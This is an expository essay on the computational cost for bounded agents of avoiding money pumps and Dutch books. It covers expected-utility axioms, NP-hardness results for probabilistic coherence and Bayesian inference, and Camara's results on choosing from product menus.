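# The computational cost of avoiding exploitation, and what it means for bounded and learned agents

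## What exploitation is, and what makes a problem computationally hard

In decision theory, an agent is exploitable if someone can offer it a set of trades or bets that are each acceptable to it but together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers and economists have long used this idea to argue that a rational agent's preferences and probabilities meet certain consistency conditions. Writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict that a sufficiently capable system will avoid exploitation and so behave as if it maximised expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces that argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and doubts its conclusion.

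Putting preferences and probabilities in order takes computation, and every real agent has a limited amount of it. An agent may therefore be unable to put its own in order even when it has reason to, although both uses suggest that it could. The question is whether an agent with limited computing power can make itself safe from exploitation over every choice that anyone might offer it.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

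A trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences through a series of trades called a money pump. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it holds A, the trader can offer it C for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it would get to what it has. It ends up with A again but three pennies poorer, and since its preferences haven't changed, the trader can start over.

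An agent with some foresight would escape this version. It would see that if it takes B it will go on to pay for A, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A and three pennies poorer. It would rather stop at C, which it prefers to A, having paid one penny. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, responds by changing the order of the offers. The trader announces three offers in advance. First, the agent may pay a penny to keep A and end the dealings. If it declines, it may swap A for B for free. If it declines again, it may swap A for C for free. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less a penny. Since the agent prefers A to B by more than a penny, it pays to keep A, which it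 already owned and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

The agent knew the whole schedule of offers from the beginning. Gustafsson requires this because losing to a trader who knows more than you need not show that anything is wrong with your preferences. Some philosophers suggest that the agent could resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that the agent would then turn down C at the last offer and keep A, even though it prefers C, which also looks like a defect.

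A Dutch book exploits an agent's probabilities through bets that together guarantee it a loss. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim, treated here as the price at which it will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. In an example from the philosopher Hajek, a credence of one half in heads means valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.60 in rain tomorrow and 0.50 in no rain. A bookmaker can sell it both bets for $1.10, and because exactly one of them pays, the agent is certain to lose $0.10. If the credences were instead 0.40 and 0.50, the bookmaker could buy both bets from the agent for $0.90 and collect $1. The agent avoids a sure loss on these two bets only if their prices add up to $1.

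The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti extends it to any number of claims. Looking ahead doesn't help the agent here, because the bookmaker can sell both bets at the same time. Pricing the two bets as a package would help, but the agent has to notice how the claims are connected. This is trivial for rain and no rain, but it may not be for fifty claims that are related in complicated ways.

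The two kinds of exploitation support different conclusions. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Dutch book arguments place no constraints on preferences. Arguments for such constraints need money pumps.

### The axioms of expected utility

A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. Expected utility theory generalises this sum. It replaces pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and objective chances with the agent's credences. The expected utility of an act a is

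EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in s.

Preferences are coherent here if they satisfy four axioms. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, and p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

- *Completeness.* Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
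- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, then it prefers a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise C to a gamble that yields B with probability p and otherwise C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B (the chance of A is high enough), and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C (the chance of C is high enough).

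An agent that satisfies all four will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, a result known as a representation theorem. It can make those choices by any process, without calculating expected utility.

The cyclic agent above violates transitivity. An agent can also violate it more mildly, by being indifferent between some of the options. To apply a money pump to these milder violations, Gustafsson first converts them into cycles, for instance by making one of the options slightly worse so that the agent prefers the other.

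An agent violates independence if it prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people find these preferences reasonable. Suppose the agent holds the one-in-three chance as a gamble in two stages. With probability two thirds it reaches a coin toss for $3 million, and otherwise it gets nothing. A trader announces that if the agent reaches the coin toss, he will offer to replace it with a sure $1 million. The agent knows that it would accept, so unless it acts now, it effectively has a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it likes less. The trader offers to go away for a penny. The agent pays, and keeps a gamble it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

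The case for completeness is more delicate. Suppose an agent has no ranking between an apple and an orange, and still has none when the apple comes with a penny less. It might swap the apple for the orange, then the orange for the apple less a penny, and end up a penny worse off. But nothing compels it to make the second swap. Gustafsson gets a pump that forces the loss only by adding a rule of caution, which has the agent avoid any step that may leave it with a worse version of something it could have had and offers no prospect of anything better. Bales cites an argument by Elliott Thornley that no such pump works for artificial agents, though Bales himself suspects that one does.

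No money pump supports the continuity axiom. The closest case involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, yet would take B over any gamble with some chance of C, however small. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and will pay the same amount to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or less. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. It may be foolish, but each penny buys a lower risk of C, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss. An agent can therefore be immune to money pumps without maximising expected utility. For example, an agent that ranks prospects by the chance of somebody's death, and considers money only to break ties, violates continuity, but no finite series of trades will cause it a sure loss.

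Gustafsson argues that a finite agent can have complete preferences even though there is no end to the pairs of prospects it would have to compare. A pocket calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, only a small procedure for working out whichever sum someone asks for, and an agent likewise needs only a procedure for ranking options when they come up. This solves the storage problem but leaves open how long the procedure takes. Addition is quick, but ranking options coherently might not be. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction written largely in support of expected utility, concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems.

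### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Here, a problem is a general question, such as whether a set of cities can be visited by a route shorter than a given length, and an instance is one particular case of it. The size n of an instance is roughly the length of its description. The standard measure of an algorithm's speed is its worst case, which is the number of steps it takes on the hardest instance of each size.

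The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n or n^2, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. At a billion steps a second, 60^2 steps take under four microseconds, while 2^60 steps take about 36 years. Faster hardware does little to offset exponential growth. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the 2^60 steps in about two weeks, but it would need about 37 years if n rose from 60 to 70.

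Polynomial time is a crude definition of "feasible in practice". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would in practice beat one taking n^10000. Such cases seldom arise, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, once researchers have found a polynomial algorithm for a problem, further effort has almost always produced one with a modest exponent.

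Many problems that look hard have solutions that are easy to recognise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take hours to assemble but only a glance to check. NP is the class of problems for which one can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. A central problem in NP is satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each of n claims makes a logical formula built from them true. One can check an assignment quickly by evaluating the formula, but there are 2^n assignments, and every known method needs exponential time on some formulas.

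Computer scientists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast method for Y would also give a fast method for X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial algorithms, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume they do. The claims of intractability below rest on that assumption.

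A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reduces satisfiability to the problem of detecting a Dutch book. Suppose an agent will sell bets on n statements, each joining three simple claims or their denials, such as "it rains, the train is on time, and the shop is open". Each bet has a price of 1 and pays n + 1 if its statement is true. A bookmaker who buys all the bets spends n. He collects at least n + 1 if any statement is true and nothing if they are all false. The agent therefore faces a guaranteed loss exactly when no possible state of the world makes all n statements false. The example statement is false if there is no rain, the train is late, or the shop is closed. Deciding whether n conditions of this form can all hold together is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard even when every condition has only three parts. A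 fast test for whether these bets are a Dutch book would therefore also solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

We can show that the agent might come out ahead by describing one state of the world in which all the statements are false, but to show that it is certain to lose, we have to rule out every such state. The rain example poses the same kind of question, but it has only two states, so we can answer it without a theory.

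NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many NP-hard problems are manageable on the instances that people actually meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives satisfiability as an example. This is less reassuring for an agent facing an exploiter, because the exploiter picks the offers, whereas nobody designs a school timetable to defeat the person drawing it up. But the exploiter has to find offers that do the damage, and that search may also take a lot of computation.

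The other limit is that finding a good solution need not be NP-hard, even when finding the best one is. Suppose a town wants to post guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one end or the other, using as few guards as possible. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Yet the town can always stay within twice the minimum by repeatedly picking a road with no guard at either end and posting guards at both, until every road is covered. No two of the roads picked share a junction, so any solution needs at least one guard for each of them, and this method uses two. Approximation like this limits how much an agent forgoes in any single choice. It doesn't by itself make the agent's choices consistent with one another, and a money pump requires inconsistent choices.

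### Compact descriptions

Avoiding exploitation takes little computation when an agent has an explicit list of options. To find the best of a thousand options, the agent goes down the list once. To check a ranking of them for violations of transitivity, it can look at every group of three. There are about 166 million such groups, which an ordinary computer can check in roughly a second.

Difficulty arises when a short description defines a very large set. If an agent can take or leave each of thirty items, there are 2^30 possible bundles, or about a billion. The description is only thirty lines long, so the size of the instance is about thirty. Checking every pair of bundles for a preference, at a billion pairs a second, would take around eighteen years. Thirty logically independent yes-or-no claims likewise define about a billion possible states of the world, and a probability distribution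 over them needs a number for each. Numerals can also be short descriptions of something very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number, rather than to the length of the numeral, is impractical even on inputs short enough to write by hand.

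A problem with a compact description can still be easy. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, an agent can compare any two bundles by adding up at most thirty numbers, without looking at the other billion bundles. A compact description rules out going through every option, but whether another method exists depends on the structure of the problem. An agent can also use a coarser description. Bales points out that maximising expected utility is tractable if the description is coarse enough, though the agent then misses distinctions that may matter to it.

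### Checking, avoiding, and avoiding to some purpose

"Is it hard to be unexploitable?" runs together at least three tasks, and they can differ enormously in cost.

One is checking whether any set of trades or bets exploits some given preferences or credences. For the agent with prices on rain and no rain, this means adding 0.60 to 0.50 and seeing that the sum isn't 1. For the n bets on three-part statements, checking is NP-hard, even when the bets are given.

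Another task is avoiding exploitation, which means choosing any preferences or credences that nobody can exploit. This can take very little computation even where checking takes a lot. For example, an agent can pick one fully specified state of the world, which settles every simple claim, such as whether it rains, whether the train is late and whether the shop is open. It then prices each statement at 1 if it is true in that state and 0 if it is false, which requires evaluating the statement only once. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit, because every bet at those prices breaks even if the chosen state is the actual one. Choosing unexploitable preferences is no harder. The agent can number the thirty items, read each bundle as a thirty-digit binary number (1 for an item in the bundle, 0 for an item left out) and use that number as the bundle's utility. These preferences satisfy all four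 axioms, and comparing two bundles takes thirty steps.

Nobody would want this agent, because it is certain of things it has no evidence for and prefers the first item alone to the other twenty-nine together. The remaining task is to choose preferences or credences that are unexploitable and also serve a given goal or fit given evidence. This is still easy for the weather. If it has rained on 55% of similar days, the agent can price rain at 0.55 and no rain at 0.45. The task may well be intractable when there are many connected claims, or when the goal depends on how the items combine.

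When a problem is intractable, the difficulty may have nothing to do with exploitation. Finding the most valuable bundle that fits a budget might be hard for any agent that wants it, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the agent. A hardness proof for that problem shows that achieving the goal takes a lot of computation. It doesn't show that an agent that falls somewhat short must be open to a sure loss, since the agent could fall short in a consistent way. Arbital illustrates the underlying point with pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to rank three toppings, and any of them stops an agent from paying for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, but consistency doesn't determine which ranking to adopt. To show that computational hardness leads to exploitability, one has to prove the stronger claim that every agent within the computing limit that does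 tolerably well by its goal or its evidence can be exploited.

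## Pricing bets on logically related claims

Bets are a natural place to look for a proof of that kind, because a theorem already settles which prices are safe.

### De Finetti's theorem and the best Dutch book

Suppose an agent names a price for each of m claims and will buy or sell a $1 bet on any of them at that price. A world is a logically possible way of settling all the claims. Two unrelated claims A and B give four worlds: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. By de Finetti's theorem, an exploiter can make a Dutch book against the agent exactly when no probability distribution over the worlds yields the agent's prices. To prove one direction, suppose some distribution yields the prices. Then every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every world.

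Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013) state the condition geometrically in *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence*. Each world gives every one of the m claims a value of one or zero, so it corresponds to a point in m-dimensional space. Prices are coherent if they are a weighted average of these points, with the probabilities of the worlds as weights.

The exploiter can find his best Dutch book by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use such a program to score the forecasts of language models. Let p_i be the agent's price for claim i, and let t_i(w) be 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 if it is false. Let b_i be the exploiter's stake, which is positive if he buys the bet and negative if he sells it. He chooses the stakes that make g as large as possible, subject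 to

Σ b_i · (t_i(w) − p_i) ≥ g for every world w, and Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

The left-hand sum is what he gains in world w. The second constraint limits his total stake, since otherwise he could keep doubling any winning set of bets. The largest possible g is the guaranteed loss per unit stake.

Suppose an agent prices $1 bets on A, B, and "A and B" at $0.60, $0.60, and $0.10. The exploiter sells it the first two bets for $1.20 and buys the third for $0.10, which leaves him with $1.10. If both claims are true, he pays out $2 and collects $1, for a profit of $0.10. If only one is true, he pays out $1 and makes the same profit. If neither is true, he keeps the $1.10. He therefore makes at least $0.10 on three $1 stakes, or 1/30 per unit stake.

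Any two of these prices are coherent without the third, so an agent that checked its prices only in pairs would miss the inconsistency among all three. Prices that meet only local coherence, a weaker standard that matters for prediction markets, can be jointly incoherent in the same way.

The exploiter cannot guarantee himself more than 1/30. If the agent lowered its prices for A and B by 1/30 each and raised its price for "A and B" by the same amount, the new prices would be 17/30, 17/30 and 4/30. These are coherent, because they follow from giving probability 4/30 to both claims being true, 13/30 to only A, and 13/30 to only B. No set of bets wins in every world at the new prices, and the old prices are better for the exploiter by at most 1/30 on each unit he stakes, so in at least one world he gains no more than 1/30.

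In general, the guaranteed loss per unit stake equals the largest gap between the agent's prices and the nearest coherent prices, which are those that make the largest gap as small as possible. Andrews and Sarkar's proof can be read as a game in which the exploiter picks stakes and an opponent picks a lottery over worlds. If the exploiter moves first, he gets the most he can guarantee in every world. If the opponent moves first, his lottery defines a set of coherent prices, and the exploiter's best reply is to stake everything on the claim whose price is furthest from its coherent price. The opponent therefore chooses the lottery that makes this gap smallest. By the minimax theorem, the exploiter gets the same amount in both cases, so the guaranteed loss is zero exactly when the agent's prices are coherent, which is de Finetti's theorem.

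The result also determines how much a cautious agent should charge to avoid exploitation. Suppose the agent adds a margin of 2 cents per dollar of stake to every bet. This prevents an exploiter from guaranteeing a profit if and only if some set of coherent prices lies within 0.02 of all the agent's original prices.

### From a linear program to an NP-hard problem

Computers can solve linear programs in time polynomial in the program's size, but this program has one constraint for every world, and n logically independent claims generate 2^n worlds. A hundred prices can therefore require 2^100 constraints, far too many to go through.

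In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) show that no method is likely to avoid listing the worlds on every input. They study a question posed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who asked whether, given some logical statements and a probability for each, any distribution over the worlds yields all of those probabilities. No distribution does in Nilsson's example, where A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3, and "A or B" has 0.6, because "A or B" must be at least as probable as A.

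The earlier reduction of satisfiability to a Dutch book used n bets, but one price is enough to prove Nilsson's problem NP-hard. If an agent prices any logical formula at 1, the price is coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable. When some world makes the formula true, a distribution can put all its probability on that world. When no world does, the agent is offering to pay $1 for a bet that can never pay out.

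Georgakopoulos and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard when no statement joins more than two simple claims. Satisfiability is easy to check for statements that short, so the difficulty has to come from the probabilities rather than from long formulas. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of colouring a network with three colours so that linked points differ. Fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once is an example of this problem.

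For every exam and each of the three slots, the agent prices the claim that the exam is in that slot at 1/3. It sets a price of 1 on each claim that an exam is not in two given slots at once, and on each claim that two clashing exams are not both in a given slot. If these prices are coherent, then in any world with positive probability, no exam is in two slots and clashing exams are in different slots. Each exam must also be in one of the slots, because its three prices add up to 1. Any such world therefore describes a working timetable. Conversely, if the college has a working timetable, it can get two more by rotating the slots, and giving each of the three timetables a probability of 1/3 produces the agent's prices. An agent that could tell whether its prices were coherent could therefore tell whether a working timetable exists.

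The problem is also in NP. If m prices are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 worlds yields them, so there is no need to write down a distribution over all 2^n worlds, which could take exponentially long. The bound comes from geometry. Any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of the corners, and in m dimensions m + 1 corners are enough. Given the list of worlds and their probabilities, one can check each price by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where the claim is true and comparing the total with the price.

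Georgakopoulos and colleagues also identify the exploiter's slow step as finding the world in which a given set of bets does worst for him. This amounts to finding the world that makes the most valuable collection of weighted statements true. The exploiter has only m stakes to choose, and a program that could find such worlds quickly would need to run only about m^2 log m times to settle whether the prices are coherent. In practice, one can start with a few worlds, find the best bets against those, look for a world where the bets fail, add it to the list and repeat. This procedure has no polynomial guarantee, but the early trials they report were promising.

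Judgements of independence make the problem harder still. If an agent holds that A and B are independent, its price for "A and B" must equal the product of its prices for A and for B, which takes the problem outside linear programming. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), the basic problem is NP-complete, but a richer version is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

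### Settling for approximate coherence

An agent might tolerate a tiny guaranteed loss. Suppose it prices each of a thousand statements at 1, when 999 of them can be true together but not all 1,000. An exploiter who sells the agent equal stakes in all of them may be guaranteed a profit of only a thousandth of the total stake. An agent that charged a small margin could ignore this loss and would need to detect only large ones.

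A theorem about satisfiability shows that this is NP-hard too. A clause here is a statement that at least one of three simple claims, or their denials, is true, such as "it rains, or the train is late, or the shop is closed". If we decide the truth of each simple claim by a coin toss, each clause has a 7/8 probability of being true, since it fails in only one of the eight possible outcomes for its three claims. So for any list of clauses, some world makes at least 7/8 of them true. Håstad (2001) proves in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be true together from lists where no world makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of them true.

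Håstad does not discuss bets, but the result applies to them. Suppose an agent prices every clause at 1. If the clauses can all be true together, its prices are coherent and its guaranteed loss is zero. If at most 7/8 + ε of them can be true together, an exploiter who sells the agent equal stakes in every clause receives 1 per unit stake and pays back at most 7/8 + ε, so the agent is certain to lose at least 1/8 − ε. It is therefore NP-hard to tell a guaranteed loss of zero from one of nearly 1/8 per unit stake.

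The loss cannot exceed 1/8 for prices like these. The coin tosses yield a price of 7/8 for every clause, so those prices are always coherent, and they differ from the agent's by only 1/8. The two cases that are hard to tell apart are therefore the best and very nearly the worst possible for this agent.

The exploiter doesn't have to tell them apart. Each bet pays at most $1, so he can sell this agent a bet on every clause for $1 and at worst break even. His lack of computing power therefore doesn't protect the agent, although it might if the prices were lower and he risked losing money.

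### Extending credences to new claims

An agent usually has to price a new claim given credences it already holds, and seldom has to check a finished list of prices. If its credences are coherent, at least one coherent price for the new claim exists, because any distribution that yields those credences also gives the new claim a probability. Usually there is a range of coherent prices. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in B can price "A and B" anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Each choice constrains later ones. If the agent chooses 0.3, it must price "A or B" at 0.9, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.2. Georgakopoulos and colleagues note that finding the range for a new claim reduces to the problem they studied.

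The agent could price all later claims quickly by finding and keeping a list of at most m + 1 worlds, with probabilities, that fits its existing credences. It could then price any new claim by adding up the probabilities of the listed worlds in which the claim is true. All its prices would be coherent because they would come from a single distribution. Finding the list is the hard step, since a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also decide quickly whether any given prices are coherent. The agent would also treat every unlisted world as impossible. With fifty independent claims and fifty credences, it would rule out all but 51 of about a quadrillion worlds, without a reason to exclude most of them.

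Researchers in artificial intelligence developed a less drastic device, the Bayesian network, which specifies how the probability of each claim depends on a few others. For example, rain may make a late train more likely, and a late train may make a late shop opening more likely. If each of fifty claims depends on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough to define a distribution over all the worlds. An agent that starts from such a network has coherent credences by construction, so it doesn't need to reconcile them.

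An agent whose credences come from a coherent distribution still has to compute them. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities from a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that these networks can encode satisfiability. A fair coin settles each simple claim, and further claims build up a formula step by step. The formula's probability is then above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies it. So an agent can have a coherent distribution and still be unable to quote the prices it implies.

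Rough prices are easy to compute when there is no evidence to take into account. The agent can simulate 10,000 worlds from its network and price each claim at the share of worlds in which it is true. For a typical claim, this will be within about 0.01 of the right price. If the agent uses the same simulated worlds for every claim, its prices are exactly coherent, because they come from one distribution over those worlds. If it runs a new simulation each time, it may price a claim at 0.503 and its denial at 0.502. An exploiter can then sell it both bets for 1.005, pay out 1 and keep 0.005. By the duality result, the exploiter's guaranteed profit per unit staked is at most the largest error in the agent's prices.

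This method works less well for very unlikely claims, since a claim with a probability of one in a billion will probably be true in none of the simulated worlds. It can fail completely once the agent has to condition on evidence. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a probability given evidence is also NP-hard. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an online textbook, states that this result covers any absolute error below 0.5 and any constant factor. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

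A made-up machine shows why evidence makes such a difference. It tosses a coin. On heads, it makes each of n simple claims true or false at random and lights a lamp if the result satisfies a given formula. On tails, it lights the lamp only if n + 10 further coins all land heads. Suppose we see the lamp on and want the probability that the first coin landed heads. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the probability is 0. If at least one does, the lamp was at least 1,024 times as likely to light after heads as after tails, so the probability is above 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. Simulating the machine won't produce such an estimate, because if few or no assignments satisfy the formula, the lamp stays off in all but an exponentially small share of runs.

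People nevertheless seem to weigh evidence quickly, and many cognitive scientists say the mind approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, argue that approximation alone cannot explain this speed, because approximate inference in unrestricted networks is usually as intractable as exact inference. They think special features of real situations also help make inference fast. One candidate is low treewidth, which roughly means that connections in the network are local. When treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values, exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the network.

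That is a good reason not to read worst-case theorems as descriptions of ordinary thought. But the theorems are more relevant to an agent that will quote a price for anything, because even if its beliefs have a simple structure, someone can ask it about a claim that connects distant parts of them. An agent that believes only that fifty coins are fair and independent has a belief network almost as simple as a network can be, yet a long formula about how the coins land can still be very hard to price to within a constant factor.

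### Coherence that follows the evidence

The agent from the previous section that is certain of one arbitrary world avoids all of this with almost no computation. Andrews and Sarkar's version is a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are coherent for any set of events, but probably very inaccurate. A similar agent that is certain fifty fair coins will all land heads will pay $50 for fifty bets, one on each coin, that each pay $1 on heads. Its expected return is $25.

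Another way to avoid exploitation with little computation is to stop quoting prices. In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) study agents that only say which bets they accept. Such an agent avoids a sure loss if at least one distribution gives every accepted bet an expected value of zero or more. An agent that accepts no bets meets this condition trivially. An agent that accepts exactly the bets that can never lose money also meets it, but recognising those bets is already NP-hard in the setting the paper studies. Benavoli and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which requires an agent to be coherent only as far as polynomial-time computation allows.

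So pricing becomes computationally hard only when coherent prices also have to follow the evidence. For clauses with three parts, Håstad's theorem lets us say fairly exactly how closely they have to follow it for this to happen. Suppose a source that has usually been reliable vouches for each clause on a list, and the agent sets its prices in polynomial time. Suppose also that the agent trusts the source enough that its prices for the clauses average at least 0.9 whenever all the clauses can be true together.

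If NP-hard problems have no polynomial algorithms, an exploiter can make a Dutch book against this agent on some lists. On some lists, the agent's prices must average at least 0.9 even though no world makes more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. Otherwise, we could solve Håstad's problem by running the agent on a list and checking its average price. An exploiter who sells the agent equal stakes in every clause on such a list takes in at least 0.9 per unit stake and pays out at most 7/8 + ε, so the agent is certain to lose at least 0.025 − ε.

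An agent that prices every clause at exactly 7/8 is safe, so it can be coherent with almost no computation if it ignores its source. But the argument applies to any fixed average above 7/8, so pricing higher exposes the agent to exploitation on some lists. The proof doesn't show how common those lists are or whether anyone could find them. Staying at 7/8 isn't irrational, since the agent may have no idea whether the clauses are consistent. But if the source is right about every clause, the agent will have sold bets worth $1 for 87.5 cents each to anyone who believed the source.

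## Choosing from many menus at once

An agent that can't search through every option has to use some shortcut, and may then pick something it ranks below another available option. Suppose an agent's knapsack holds 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £30 to the agent. Items B and C each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £24. The agent packs the item with the highest value per kilogram, then adds anything that still fits. It packs A first, because A is worth £5 per kilogram and the others are worth £4.80, and this leaves no room for B or C. The agent ends up with £30 worth of items, although B and C would have fitted exactly and are worth £48 together.

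If a trader now offers B and C for A and a penny, the agent only has to compare £48 with £30, and it accepts. It has a penny less than if it had packed B and C at the start. The trader can then invite it to unpack and choose again from all three items for free. The agent could choose B and C again, but its shortcut picks A. The trader then sells it B and C for another penny, so the shortcut has produced a money pump.

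The pump works because the agent packs by one standard and compares bundles by another. The agent could stop it by comparing whatever its shortcut picks with what it already had, or by trusting the shortcut completely. Packing by value per kilogram gives the same result as ranking bundles by the binary numbers from the first section, with A as the first digit, B as the second and C as the third. A alone is 100, which is larger than 011 for B and C. An agent that ranked bundles this way would refuse to pay for the trade, so nobody could pump it, but it would be stuck with £30 worth of goods.

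With three items the agent could try all eight bundles, but with a hundred it would need a better method. Packing a knapsack optimally is NP-hard. The weight limit makes it hard, since taking one item can rule out others. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) shows that choosing can be just as hard when no choice rules out any other.

### Product menus

Each of Camara's outcomes has n parts, x_1 to x_n, each between 0 and 1. The parts might be incomes from n assets or quantities of n goods. For each part, the agent gets a separate menu of lotteries and picks one lottery from it. Camara calls the collection of menus a product menu, because any pick from one menu can be combined with any pick from another. Like the list of thirty items in the first section, a product menu is a short description of a very large set of combinations. The lotteries can depend on the same events,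 so one may pay out exactly when another doesn't.

A choice rule determines what the agent picks from every product menu and every pair of complete n-part lotteries. The rule is coherent if its choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function u(x_1, …, x_n). It is tractable if a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can produce the choices in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. Both conditions apply to the rule as a whole. An agent can always memorise the best answers to a finite list of menus, so observing a limited number of choices may reveal little about the rule. Camara cites Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), who showed that any finite record of purchases that fits some utility function also fits a tractable one.

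Some product menus are easy to choose from. If nothing is uncertain and more is always better, the agent takes the largest amount on each menu. An agent can also choose from each menu separately if its utility is separable, meaning it is a sum of parts that each depend on one choice. This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the lotteries are correlated. Economists call choosing this way narrow choice bracketing.

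Camara's Theorem 1 concerns symmetric utility functions, meaning that the agent doesn't care which part of the outcome gets which amount. Maximising expected utility on product menus is NP-hard for every symmetric utility function that isn't separable. So if P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, a coherent and tractable rule with a symmetric utility function must have one that is also separable.

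This rules out a lot of ordinary behaviour. An investor who cares only about her total income has a utility of the form f(x_1 + … + x_n), which is separable only if f is linear. She must then be indifferent between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) gives the example of an insurance company that can accept or reject a contract from each of n clients. The company's utility is a nonlinear function of its total profit, perhaps because it is risk-averse or because bankruptcy is costly. It has no budget limit and can accept any set of contracts, yet choosing the best set is NP-hard.

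### The proof for someone who can eat one fruit

Camara first proves a simple case. A person wants fruit but can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so her utility is the largest of x_1 to x_n. The proof turns a known NP-hard problem into menus for her. The problem has a list of m clauses like those in the previous section, but with two simple claims in each instead of three. The task is to find an assignment of true and false that makes as many clauses true as possible.

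Take these three clauses:

1. It rains, or the train is late.
2. It doesn't rain, or the shop is closed.
3. The train is on time, or the shop is closed.

Someone will draw one of the clauses at random. For each simple claim, the person gets a menu of two tickets. The "true" ticket wins a piece of fruit if the claim being true would satisfy the drawn clause, and the "false" ticket wins if the claim being false would satisfy it. For rain, the "true" ticket wins on clause 1 and the "false" ticket wins on clause 2. For the late train, "true" wins on clause 1 and "false" on clause 3. For the closed shop, "true" wins on clauses 2 and 3, and "false" never wins.

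Picking one ticket from each menu means choosing an assignment. When the draw picks a clause, at least one of her tickets wins if and only if her assignment makes that clause true. If two tickets win, the second adds nothing, since she can eat only one piece. Her chance of eating fruit is therefore the share of clauses that her assignment makes true, and the best set of tickets gives the assignment with the most true clauses. Writing out the menus takes very little time, so if she could always choose the best tickets in polynomial time, we could use her choices to solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

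The example also shows how narrow bracketing goes wrong. The two rain tickets each win a third of the time, as do the two train tickets, so someone who considers one menu at a time has no reason to prefer either ticket in a pair. She might take "false" for both, along with "true" for the shop, and get fruit on only two of the three clauses. If she had taken "true" for rain and for the shop, she would have got fruit every time.

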